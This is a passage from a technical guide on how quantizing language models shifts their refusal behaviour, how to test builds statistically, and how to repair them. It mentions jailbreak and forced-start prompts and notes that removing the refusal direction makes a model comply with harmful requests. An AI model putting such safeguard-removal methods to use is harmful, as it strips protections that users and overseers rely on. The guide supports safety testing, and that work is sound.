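Refusal of harmful prompts rose by more points, so it might seem that the build has improved a little. But points aren't directly comparable between a rate near 50% and a rate near 10%. A standard measure from signal detection theory, *d′*, allows for this. It treats the model as if it gave each request a danger score and refused everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both kinds of refusal and leaves d′ unchanged, while better recognition of harm raises d′:

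d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the original, d′ = 0.13 − (−1.31) = 1.44, and for the 4-bit build it is 0.39 − (−1.03) = 1.42. The comparison is rough because Kaya counted partial answers as compliance on the harmful prompts and as refusal on the harmless ones. Still, there is no sign that the 4-bit build separates harmful from harmless prompts any better. It just seems more likely to refuse requests written in this style.

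The evidence that over-refusal increased is weaker than the evidence that compliance dropped. The p-value of 0.017 for over-refusal comes from an uncorrected exploratory comparison, and on XSTest's plainer safe prompts, 15 labels changed in one direction and 14 in the other. If an application's users often write role-play or other elaborate prompts, its developers should test more harmless requests of that kind before accepting the build.

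### Reaching a verdict

The tester should judge each prompt set separately, and should fix the margin and the main comparisons before the run. If the result is unclear, the tester should add new prompts up to a limit decided in advance. Adding a few at a time and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms.

| What the comparison shows | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
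| The 8-bit build shifts by a similar amount, or two runs of the original clearly differ | No verdict yet | Check the template, software, settings and judge, then repeat the run |
| The shift is significant after correction, and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Changed | Check harmless prompts to see what kind of change it is, then repair the build or choose another |
| The shift is significant after correction, but the 90% interval is inside the margin | Changed, by less than the margin | Accept it only if the margin is small compared with the original's rate |
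| The shift is not significant, the 90% interval is inside the margin, and human labels support the judge | Equivalent on these prompts | Accept this file for this use, and record its hash |
| The shift is not significant after correction, and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Not enough data | Add new prompts, or treat the build as untested |

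## Why rounding changes refusal, and which quick checks miss it

At temperature 0, a model refuses whenever the beginning of a refusal is even slightly more likely than the beginning of an answer. A refusal that the model very nearly didn't give therefore looks exactly like one that it would always give. The *margin* measures how strong the preference is:

m = ln(probability of starting to refuse / probability of starting to comply)

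If those are the only two options, a margin of 0.2 means a 55% chance of refusal and a 45% chance of compliance, and a margin of 2 means 88% and 12%. At zero the options are tied, and with a negative margin the model complies. Real replies are less clear-cut, because a model can open cautiously and comply a few sentences later, but this simple version explains a good deal.

Rounding the weights slightly changes every number the model computes, including the margin. Suppose the change in the margin is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.5. A refusal flips if the change is negative and larger than the margin:

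probability of a flip = Φ(−m / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a margin of 0.2, the probability is Φ(−0.4), or 34%. For a margin of 2, it is Φ(−4), about one in 30,000. Almost all the changes should therefore come from prompts where the original model was close to a tie.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can choose the better of two. At least 89% of the decisions that flipped at four bits had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and format. It did worse on chat models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. A model deciding whether to refuse is more like those judges than like a reward model, so the formula is better for identifying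 fragile prompts than for predicting how many will flip.

Smaller models seem to make more fragile decisions. In one family of reward models, Shewale and colleagues found that 24.9% of decisions were within 2σ of a tie in the model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0% in the model with 8 billion. If refusal follows the same pattern, larger models should lose less of it when quantized to four bits, but nobody has established that refusal follows this pattern.

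### How many bits does a refusal need?

*QuantiBias* (2026) turns the formula around to ask how many bits keep the probability of a flip below a chosen limit. Each extra bit halves σ, so the answer is:

b ≥ ½ log₂(κz² / m²)

Here κ measures how sensitive the margin is to weight errors, and z is 1.645 for a limit of 5%. If σ is 0.5 at four bits, κ is 64. A refusal with a margin of 0.2 then needs just over six bits, and halving the margin adds one more bit.

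On this account, no single bit width is safe for every behaviour. *QuantiBias* contrasts refusal, which usually has wide margins, with biased answers to open-ended questions, which have narrow ones. By the same reasoning, a precision that preserves refusals of plain harmful requests may not preserve refusals of jailbreak prompts, which narrow the margin by making compliance more likely.

No precision stops every flip, because a large set of prompts will include some that are almost exactly tied.

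### Unbiased errors can still lower refusal

Errors that push towards refusal as often as towards compliance can still lower the refusal rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, and 100 of them are close cases, of which the original model refuses 90 and complies with 10. If each close case has a 20% chance of flipping and the other 900 prompts don't change, the quantized model loses 18 refusals and gains 2 on average, so the refusal rate falls by 1.6 percentage points.

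On harmless prompts, the same errors increase refusals. The model answers most of the close cases there, so more answers turn into refusals than the reverse. Unbiased errors should therefore make a model refuse slightly fewer harmful prompts and slightly more harmless ones.

Close cases are not all equally likely to flip. In the reward models, close decisions that were originally wrong were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as those that were originally correct. Quantization still usually broke more decisions than it fixed, because between 68% and 84% of close decisions were originally correct. In the example above, doubling the chance of flipping for the ten compliances would raise the gain to 4 refusals, still far fewer than the 18 lost.

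*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the margin argument to agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It concludes that quantization mostly amplifies failures that the original model already has. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to call tools that didn't exist, and quantization made this worse. This suggests a quick check of how often the original fails. SmolLM3-3B fits the pattern, since it had the weakest safety in the audit by Prasad and Pal and lost the most at four bits. But the original's failure rate is a poor predictor of how much quantization will increase failures. In the agent study, one Qwen model's failure rate started at 0.26% and rose by 0.95 percentage points, while another's started at 0.38% and rose by only 0.09 points.

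Unbiased errors also can't explain the changes in Llama-3.2-3B, where something pushed many of the margins in the same direction. The original complied with almost half of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so random flips should have roughly cancelled out, but the 4-bit build reversed 30% of the original's compliances and only 6% of its other responses. The MXFP4 build shows the bias more clearly. Of the 562 plain harmful requests, the original complied with 36. The build stopped complying with 29 of those and started complying with only one other request. Because the original refused most of the requests, unbiased errors should have raised compliance.

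That can happen because a build's rounding errors are fixed, so the same errors apply to every prompt. The errors may average out to zero across the weights while their combined effect on similar prompts does not. A shared shift of 0.3 towards compliance would turn every refusal with a margin below 0.3 into an answer, and no answers into refusals.

Researchers disagree about what quantization typically does to margins. According to Kaya, Wu and colleagues (2026) found across sixteen models that it shrinks them. Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat* that rounding shifted margins by a roughly constant amount, but they tested a 421-million-weight model that chooses between listed options, not a chat model. Shrinking a margin can't change its sign, but it leaves the refusal more exposed to other errors, and to random sampling if the temperature is above zero. A constant shift, by contrast,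 changes decisions directly, and mostly in one direction.

Under both accounts, the original model's margins indicate which decisions are most likely to flip. In Khan and Tiwari's four-bit tests, a randomly chosen decision that flipped had a 91% chance of having a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that didn't. A tester could use the margins to find sensitive prompts, provided the set includes close compliances as well as close refusals. If it contained only close refusals, rounding could remove refusals but not add any, so even unbiased errors would look like weaker refusal.

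### Does the pattern of the errors matter, or only their size?

Any change to its weights, not just 4-bit rounding, might make Llama-3.2-3B more cautious. Kaya tested this by changing the weights as much as rounding does, but in other patterns.

He first calculated the rounding error of every weight in the 4-bit build. He then made 16-bit copies of the model and added altered versions of these errors to their weights. One copy had every error reversed, so a weight rounded up by 0.02 went down by 0.02. Three had the errors shuffled within their groups of 64, and three had random errors of the same overall size. Two more had the real errors at half and double size. As a check, he added the real errors unchanged, which reproduced the two builds' shifts to within 1.4 and 0.5 points.

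The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, for the two combinations of model and prompts where the 4-bit build had clearly shifted.

| Errors added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors (the 4-bit build) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
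| Average of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real errors at half strength | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors at double strength | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the errors can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled and random errors hardly moved either model on average. If only size mattered, they should have moved each model about as far as the real errors did, and in the same direction. The reversed errors gave estimates of the opposite sign, and the shift grew steadily with the strength of the real errors. Neither reversed result is statistically significant by itself (the 95% intervals are −6.0 to 0.0 and −0.2 to +7.8), but each is clearly different from the result with the real errors.

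The experiment also counts against unbiased flips as the main cause of Qwen2.5-3B's shift. The original model complied with only 18% of the forced-start prompts, so unbiased errors should have raised compliance whatever their pattern, because there were more non-compliant responses to flip. The six shuffled and random versions raised it by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. This is well supported in the sense that the shifts are not a general response to disturbing the weights. But the results don't show that quantization is more dangerous than random noise of the same size, because the random versions varied so much. For Llama, their shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and three of the six had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Their standard deviation was about 5 points, which puts the real build less than two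 standard deviations from their average, so a seventh random version could plausibly have shifted as far. Kaya's interval for the gap between the real and random errors (5.9 to 12.3 points for Llama) accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for having only six random versions. The real build stands out more for Qwen2.5-3B, at nearly three standard deviations from the average.

Llama may also tend to become more cautious. The shuffled versions, which keep each group's set of errors and change only which weight gets which error, lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, almost half the real shift. MXFP4 lowered it by 16.0 points and GPTQ by 5.2, even though MXFP4's errors had almost nothing in common with those of the default build. But AWQ and Q4_K_M gave small, non-significant increases. Two settings with six random versions each are too few to separate a moderate tendency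 of the model from the chance effects of a particular build.

Either way, changing the tool, the group size or the example text produces different rounding errors, so the new build's refusal behaviour can shift by a different amount or in the other direction. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's. Two careful audits of "the 4-bit version" of a model can therefore disagree and both be correct, if they tested different builds.

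### The refusal direction survives while behaviour changes

If the rounding errors push many prompts towards or away from refusal, it should be possible to see this inside the model and skip the replies. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one pattern in these numbers largely controls refusal. The pattern is the difference between two averages:

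r = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

This is the *refusal direction*. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for it in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 128 prompts of each kind to calculate it and 32 more to select the best layer and token position. Suppressing it made the compressed models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction helps cause refusal in compressed models too.

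In their 8-bit and AWQ builds, the direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. Kaya reports a cosine similarity above 0.99. This measure is 1 for two patterns that point exactly the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Kadadekar found values above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build he examined, including those he had classed as dangerous.

Chhabra and Khalili suggest that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones, in which the direction usually moved to another layer or token position. Their results for two copies of Llama-3-8B, pruned using different example text, raise some doubt. Jailbreak suffixes succeeded 4% of the time in the copy where the direction moved to a different layer and 13% of the time in the copy where it stayed in the same layer and position, compared with 1% for the original model. They also don't report attack success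 for the quantized models, so the comparison can't show whether an unchanged direction kept those models safe.

Behaviour can change while the refusal direction stays the same, because cosine similarity doesn't measure how far along that direction a prompt's activations lie. Kaya also measured this position, by projecting the activations at the start of each reply onto the original model's refusal direction. A lower value should mean the model is closer to complying. For the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, the value fell by 0.80 with the real rounding errors and rose by 0.13 with the errors reversed. For Llama on jailbreaks, it rose by 0.13 with the real errors and fell by 0.13 with the reversed ones. All four changes match the changes in behaviour.

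However, the projection doesn't work as a test for bad builds. One of the random versions of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither significantly raised compliance. On jailbreak prompts, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, but compliance didn't shift. With Llama's errors at double strength, compliance dropped by 17.8 points while the projection moved in the wrong direction. Across the builds of each model, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 for Llama, which was barely significant.

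### Neurons linked to safety

In each layer of the original model, Kadadekar picked the 5% of neurons (the individual numbers in a layer's activations) whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷).

The ratio was no higher in the dangerous builds than in the others (p = 0.979), so it can't be used to decide which builds to reject, and the extra error doesn't seem to explain why refusal suffers. One possible reason for the extra error is that neurons with large differences between prompts tend to be very active, and errors in large numbers are usually larger. If so, the ratio would be weak evidence about safety.

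Kadadekar's negative results for internal measurements also need some caution. Some of the builds he classed as dangerous may have lost refusals because the software changed, which no measurement of the weights could have predicted. Kaya's results are better evidence against relying on internal measurements, because all the builds he compared in this way ran in the same software.

### Perplexity barely notices small errors

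Perplexity is the most common quick check on a new build. Kaya used a close relative, the average drop in the log-probability that a build assigns to the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The results for Llama-3.2-3B show why such a check can miss a change in refusal:

| Strength of the rounding errors | Drop in log-probability per token | Equivalent rise in perplexity | Shift in compliance on jailbreaks |
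|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.005 | 0.5% | −5.8 |
| Full (the 4-bit build) | 0.038 | 3.9% | −10.3 |
| Double | 0.224 | 25% | −17.8 |

With the rounding errors at half strength, few people would notice the change in perplexity, but the model's compliance rate on the jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Each time the errors doubled, the loss in log-probability grew six- to eightfold, while the shift in compliance less than doubled.

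Prediction loss and the refusal margin change at different rates as rounding errors grow. No model can predict the original's replies better, on average, than the original itself, so the original's loss on them is at a minimum. Small errors therefore raise the loss only slightly, at first in proportion to the square of the errors. The refusal margin isn't at a minimum or maximum, so it changes in proportion to the errors themselves. Halving the errors halves the change in the margin but cuts the increase in loss to about a quarter.

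Perplexity can also give false alarms. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost log-probability equivalent to a 30% rise in perplexity, but its forced-start compliance fell by only 0.7 points. The six shuffled and random versions of Llama all lost more log-probability than its 4-bit build, but their compliance hardly changed on average.

Perplexity is still a quick way to catch a broken build, but neither a good score nor a mediocre one says much about refusal.

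### Divergence and entropy count changes without their direction

More careful reports on quantized models compare the full list of next-token probabilities in the original (p) and the build (q). There are two common measures:

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

KL divergence = Σ p ln(p / q)

Another check, first-token entropy (−Σ p ln p), measures how widely a model's probability is spread across possible first tokens. A simplified example with only two possible openings, refusing and complying, shows what all three checks miss.

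| Refuse / comply, original | Refuse / comply, build | Decision at temperature 0 | Total variation | KL divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 45% / 55% | Changes to complying | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| 45% / 55% | 55% / 45% | Changes to refusing | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| 95% / 5% | 85% / 15% | Still refuses | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.20 → 0.42 |

A lost refusal and a new refusal get the same scores. The prompt where quantization doesn't change whether the model refuses has the highest KL divergence, and it is the only prompt where entropy changes.

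Averaged over a long text, total variation estimates how often the model's most likely token changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so a value of 0.08 means that about 8% of tokens change. KL divergence is harder to interpret because its relation to changed tokens depends on the model and the text. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different original models and texts, the one with more changed tokens had the better KL score in 11% of cases and the better total variation score in 1%.

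Total variation is therefore the better published figure for comparing two builds. But it estimates churn, which is a poor guide to a shift in refusal. Felicio also found that compression pushed close decisions towards the leading token about as often as away from it. An average like that would hide a shift towards complying on a few hundred harmful prompts.

The effect of rounding also depends on the text. In Khan and Tiwari's model, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on the kind of material it was trained for and 21.4% on unfamiliar benchmark questions. Low divergence on Wikipedia articles therefore doesn't mean low divergence on jailbreaks. Measuring divergence at the first few tokens of replies to harmful prompts would be more relevant, and recording whether each margin rose or fell would show the direction of the change. This measure would still need to be checked against labelled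 replies, a test that the projection onto the refusal direction failed.

Kadadekar tested first-token entropy directly and found that changes in it didn't distinguish dangerous builds from neutral ones (p = 0.606). Changes in the models' confidence didn't either. The doubtful labels weaken this evidence, but the example above gives a reason to expect the same result with reliable labels.

### Looking for danger words before the reply

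*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither replies nor a judge. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) for translating a model's activations into words the model is ready to output. The lens estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer on average, and uses this estimate to rank the vocabulary. *J-space* is the part of a model's activity that can be read this way.

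The protocol runs each prompt through the model once and stops just before the first word of the reply. At every layer, it takes the 100 top-ranked tokens and counts how many belong to a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. It does the same with a list of words about complying. It then compares 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. *SafetyAUC* is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count of safety words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *ComplAUC* is the same for compliance words. The two combine into *Safety Headroom*:

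Safety Headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

For Qwen3-4B, this value is 0.973 − (0.497 − 0.5) = 0.976 at 16 bits and 0.969 − (0.545 − 0.5) = 0.924 at 4 bits, a drop of 0.052. Nearly all of the drop comes from the compliance words.

The protocol can detect a model whose safety training someone has deliberately undone. A copy of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed had a SafetyAUC of only 0.593, and 90.4% of its replies to the harmful prompts were harmful. The results for ordinary 4-bit builds are harder to interpret:

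| Model | Change in Safety Headroom | Harmful replies, 16-bit → 4-bit | Refusals of harmful prompts, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |

Headroom fell in all three Qwen models, but none gave more harmful replies, and all refused slightly more often. Prosvirnin and colleagues see such drops as an early warning of weaknesses that harder attacks could expose. They didn't try harder attacks on the same builds, so the drops could equally be false alarms.

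A build could also lose headroom because it has become more cautious. Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that words on the compliance list also appear in polite refusals, when a model offers to help with something else, so refusing more often or more politely could reduce headroom. They present the protocol as a way to compare models before behavioural testing and say that passing it doesn't certify safety. For now, a large drop in headroom is a reason to test a build on more difficult prompts, but the refusal test is still worth running when the drop is small.

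### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar's own quick check looks at the wording of refusals. A chat model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. He noticed that builds which refused less also varied these openings more, and turned this into a score called the *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI). It uses four changes between the original and the build:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
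- the number of different openings per refusal
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal

The score is a weighted sum of the size of each feature's change, whether up or down, rescaled to between 0 and 1 across all the builds in the audit. The weights reflect how closely each feature followed the loss of refusal. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. The build scored 0.43, which counts as high risk.

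With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all ten builds that had kept their quality and lost refusals. It also flagged 12 of the other 35 and put the remaining 23 in the low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds. Even without that problem, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. He recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and got the same result. But other builds of the same model stayed in the data, and the features and cutoffs didn't change, so this didn't test the screen on new models.

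Much simpler measures did almost as well. Counting different openings alone found nine of the ten bad builds. The change in the refusal rate found only eight, which is puzzling because Kadadekar defined a bad build partly by a large loss of refusals.

The screen also flagged every AWQ and GPTQ build, all of which are affected by the change of software. A missing chat template would change how refusals open even if rounding had done no harm. So the score could be useful in a way Kadadekar didn't intend, because a sudden change in wording is a good reason to check the template before blaming the format.

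Kadadekar recommends using a high score to send a build for safety testing, never using a low one to approve it, and recalibrating the screen for any new setup. Following this advice saves a tester very little work, because calculating the score requires replies to harmful prompts from both the original model and the build, and a judge can label those replies directly. Kadadekar's judge labelled 21,096 replies in about 15 hours on a laptop's graphics processor. At that speed, labelling a build's replies to all 520 AdvBench requests takes about 22 minutes.

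## Repairing a build whose refusal has changed

When a build fails its refusal test, the repair that needs the least computing power or memory is to throw the build away and make another. The alternatives are to change how the tool compresses the model, train the finished build, retrain the original, or put a filter in front of the model. Developers of these alternatives have tested them mainly on harmful requests.

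Most of these methods push a model towards refusing, so they don't help a build that already refuses too much. If refusal drops only when the serving program compresses the key-value cache, the cache settings need to change and the weights can stay as they are.

### Make a different build

A new build needs only the original model, a quantization tool and another round of testing. The new build replaces every rounding error, so the shift in refusal may disappear, as it seems to have done in Kaya's Q4_K_M builds, or a different shift may replace it.

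An 8-bit build is the more predictable choice if it fits in memory. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compared several formats on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, averaged over three runs. LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method that also rounds the activations. The last column gives results for a repair that keeps some weights at 16 bits.

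| Model and language | Original | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 54.5 |
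| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 89.1 |

In English, the quantization format barely mattered for Gemma and Qwen. In Korean, Gemma lost 5.6 points with AWQ and 7.0 with GPTQ, but only 1.1 with LLM.int8(). Irrelevant and nonsensical replies didn't count as safe, so some of these losses may come from broken replies rather than harmful ones.

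Llama's GPTQ build lost more than half of its safe replies in both Korean and Arabic. Its score on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice safety test, also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so the build was probably damaged more generally, and an ordinary quality check would have caught that.

An 8-bit replacement still needs its own refusal test, because *Q-resafe* reports an attack success rate of 19.2% with LLM.int8(), compared with 0.3% for its 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, the paper doesn't name the model behind the 19.2% or give that model's rate before quantization under the same conditions.

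If someone makes ten builds and keeps the one with the smallest measured loss, that build probably did well partly by luck on the prompts used, so the final test needs new prompts.

### Keep the sensitive weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection rounds only the weights that seem to matter least for safety and fairness. It needs the 16-bit original and enough memory to calculate gradients, which measure how much the model's prediction loss changes when a weight changes. It involves no training:

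1. For each weight, average the squared gradient over 128 examples from AdvBench. Call this I_safe.
2. Do the same with ordinary instructions from a dataset called Dolly. Call this I_gen.
3. Calculate the safety score, in which β sets how much general usefulness counts (the developers used 1):

   SafeScore = I_safe − β × I_gen

4. Calculate a similar fairness score, using stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and add the two scores.
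5. Keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and round the rest to four bits with AWQ.

With 60% of its weights kept at 16 bits and 40% rounded to 4 bits, the repaired build averages 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales and a record of which weights are unrounded. A model with eight billion weights would take up over 11 GB, more than an 8-bit build. Standard formats such as Q4_K also can't store individual 16-bit weights, so the file would need special software.

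Protecting only 20% of the weights would lower the average to 6.4 bits. With that setting, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 4.8%, compared with 6.1% for the original, on Do-Not-Answer, a set of English requests a model should decline. Its SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points. The Korean and Arabic results are for the 60% version.

Those results are impressive but odd. With AWQ alone, 9.6% of Llama's Korean replies were safe. Protecting the weights raised this to 66.1%, far above the original model's 15.2%. Protection should bring a build closer to the original, so something other than repairing rounding damage must have contributed. One possibility is a general increase in refusal, but none of the safety tests measured over-refusal.

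The developers report that the protected builds followed ordinary instructions about as well as the originals on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model. A general collapse is therefore unlikely, but AlpacaEval doesn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. An ordinary 8-bit build is worth trying first if there is room for 11 bits per weight.

### Steer the build away from the pretrained model

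Ordinary quantization is designed to keep a build close to the original model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment-aware quantization, which also pushes the build away from the pretrained model, the version that existed before the developer trained it to behave as an assistant. The method therefore needs the weights of both the original and the pretrained model.

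Before rounding, the tool multiplies each weight matrix W by a matrix T and the layer's inputs X by its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, this changes nothing. With rounding, the choice of T affects the errors, much as AWQ's factors do. The tool learns T from 128 passages of Wikipedia text by comparing the next-token probabilities of the aligned model (p_A), the pretrained model (p_P) and the build (p_Q):

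loss = KL(p_A ‖ p_Q) − α × KL(p_P ‖ p_Q)

The first KL divergence covers the 500 tokens most likely under the aligned model and keeps the build's predictions close to that model's. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the aligned and pretrained models differ most. The loss subtracts this second divergence, so it falls as the build moves away from the pretrained model. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75. GPTQ then rounds the weights.

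This loss can favour a build that refuses more often than the original aligned model. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the aligned model refuses with a probability of 90% and the pretrained model with 30%. The loss is −0.40 for a build that refuses with a probability of 80%, −0.77 at 90% and −1.11 at 95%. Lower is better, so the 95% build scores better than the one that matches the original.

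Wee and colleagues argue that a simpler version, with α = 1 and the full vocabulary, reaches its minimum when the build matches the aligned model exactly. The example contradicts this, because the loss with α = 1 falls from −1.03 at 90% to −1.48 at 95%. In practice, T can change only the rounding errors, which limits the overshoot. Over-refusal is still an obvious thing to test, but the main measures were perplexity, general tasks and SafetyBench.

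The closest comparison is with OSTQuant, which also learns a transformation but doesn't steer away from the pretrained model:

| SafetyBench score | Original | OSTQuant | Alignment-aware quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 65.5%, compared with 65.3% for OSTQuant and 68.0% for the original model. Perplexity rose from 7.23 to 8.41, slightly more than with OSTQuant. General performance was therefore little worse than with OSTQuant, but only Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose by more than a point. That gain may also be slightly overstated, since Wee and colleagues compared values of α on the same model and test, and the score varied between 58.1 and 60.1.

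A bigger problem is that SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal, and even an uncensored model can do well on it. Wee and colleagues also plot attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B, and their build did best there, but this evidence is much narrower.

All these builds also had 4-bit activations, which is harsher compression than most people use on a personal computer. Wee and colleagues leave builds that round only the weights, such as Q4_K_M, to future work. The method is quick to try where the software supports it, taking about 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

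### Restore refusal lost in fine-tuning

Sometimes a chat model stops refusing before it is compressed, because fine-tuning it for a particular task can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the compression step to restore them.

Their method needs the aligned model from before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model, and both harmful and harmless prompts. It doesn't need examples of good refusals. There are two steps:

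1. At every layer of the aligned model, fit a simple classifier that separates the activations h on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. Its score is wᵀh + b, which is positive on the harmful side. Tan and colleagues used 500 prompts of each kind to fit and test the classifiers.
2. Compress the fine-tuned model layer by layer, adjusting how the tool scales and clips the numbers before rounding. This step used another 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples. For harmless prompts, minimise the change in the layer's output. For harmful prompts, minimise a loss that falls as the activations move further onto the harmful side:

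   harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

   harmful: λ × log(1 + exp(−(wᵀĥ + b)))

The hats mark the compressed weights and activations, and λ sets how much the harmful prompts count. The idea is that fine-tuning has blurred the difference between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model, and that restoring the difference brings back the refusals.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, a tenth of which they had replaced with harmful examples, and then applied the method at eight bits:

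| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Best competing method | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% | 15.0% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 9.8% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, Llama's rate was 3.1%, and the method lowered it to 0.8%. The method took about 40 minutes for a 7B model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

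These are large improvements for little work, but they don't show that the method can repair damage from rounding. The method was also weaker at four bits, where 13.6% of Llama's replies were harmful and MMLU fell to 45.4%. When activations were also reduced to 4 bits, the rate of harmful replies dropped to 2.9%, but only because the output had become less coherent, so Tan and colleagues rightly call that figure meaningless.

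The experiments didn't test for over-refusal. The classifiers learn from ordinary instructions and clearly harmful requests, so nothing teaches them how to classify a harmless question that sounds alarming. Compression could make the model more likely to refuse such questions as well as harmful ones.

### Train the finished build

*Q-resafe* repairs a build that already exists. It needs the original, the build, a set of prompts and a graphics processor suitable for training. It uses direct preference optimization, with pairs of replies from the two models:

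1. Give each prompt x to both models. Label the original's reply y⁺ as the better one and the build's reply y⁻ as the worse one. Nobody has to write or rate any replies.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. Select the top 60% for training, and repeat the selection from time to time.
3. Train a small correction to the selected weights and round it to the build's format. Here Q₀ is the unpatched build, Q is the patched one, A and B are narrow matrices that together form the correction, and M blocks changes to the other weights:

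   Q = Q₀ + round(M ⊙ AB)

The training minimises this loss, where π(y) is the probability that a build gives to a reply and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1:

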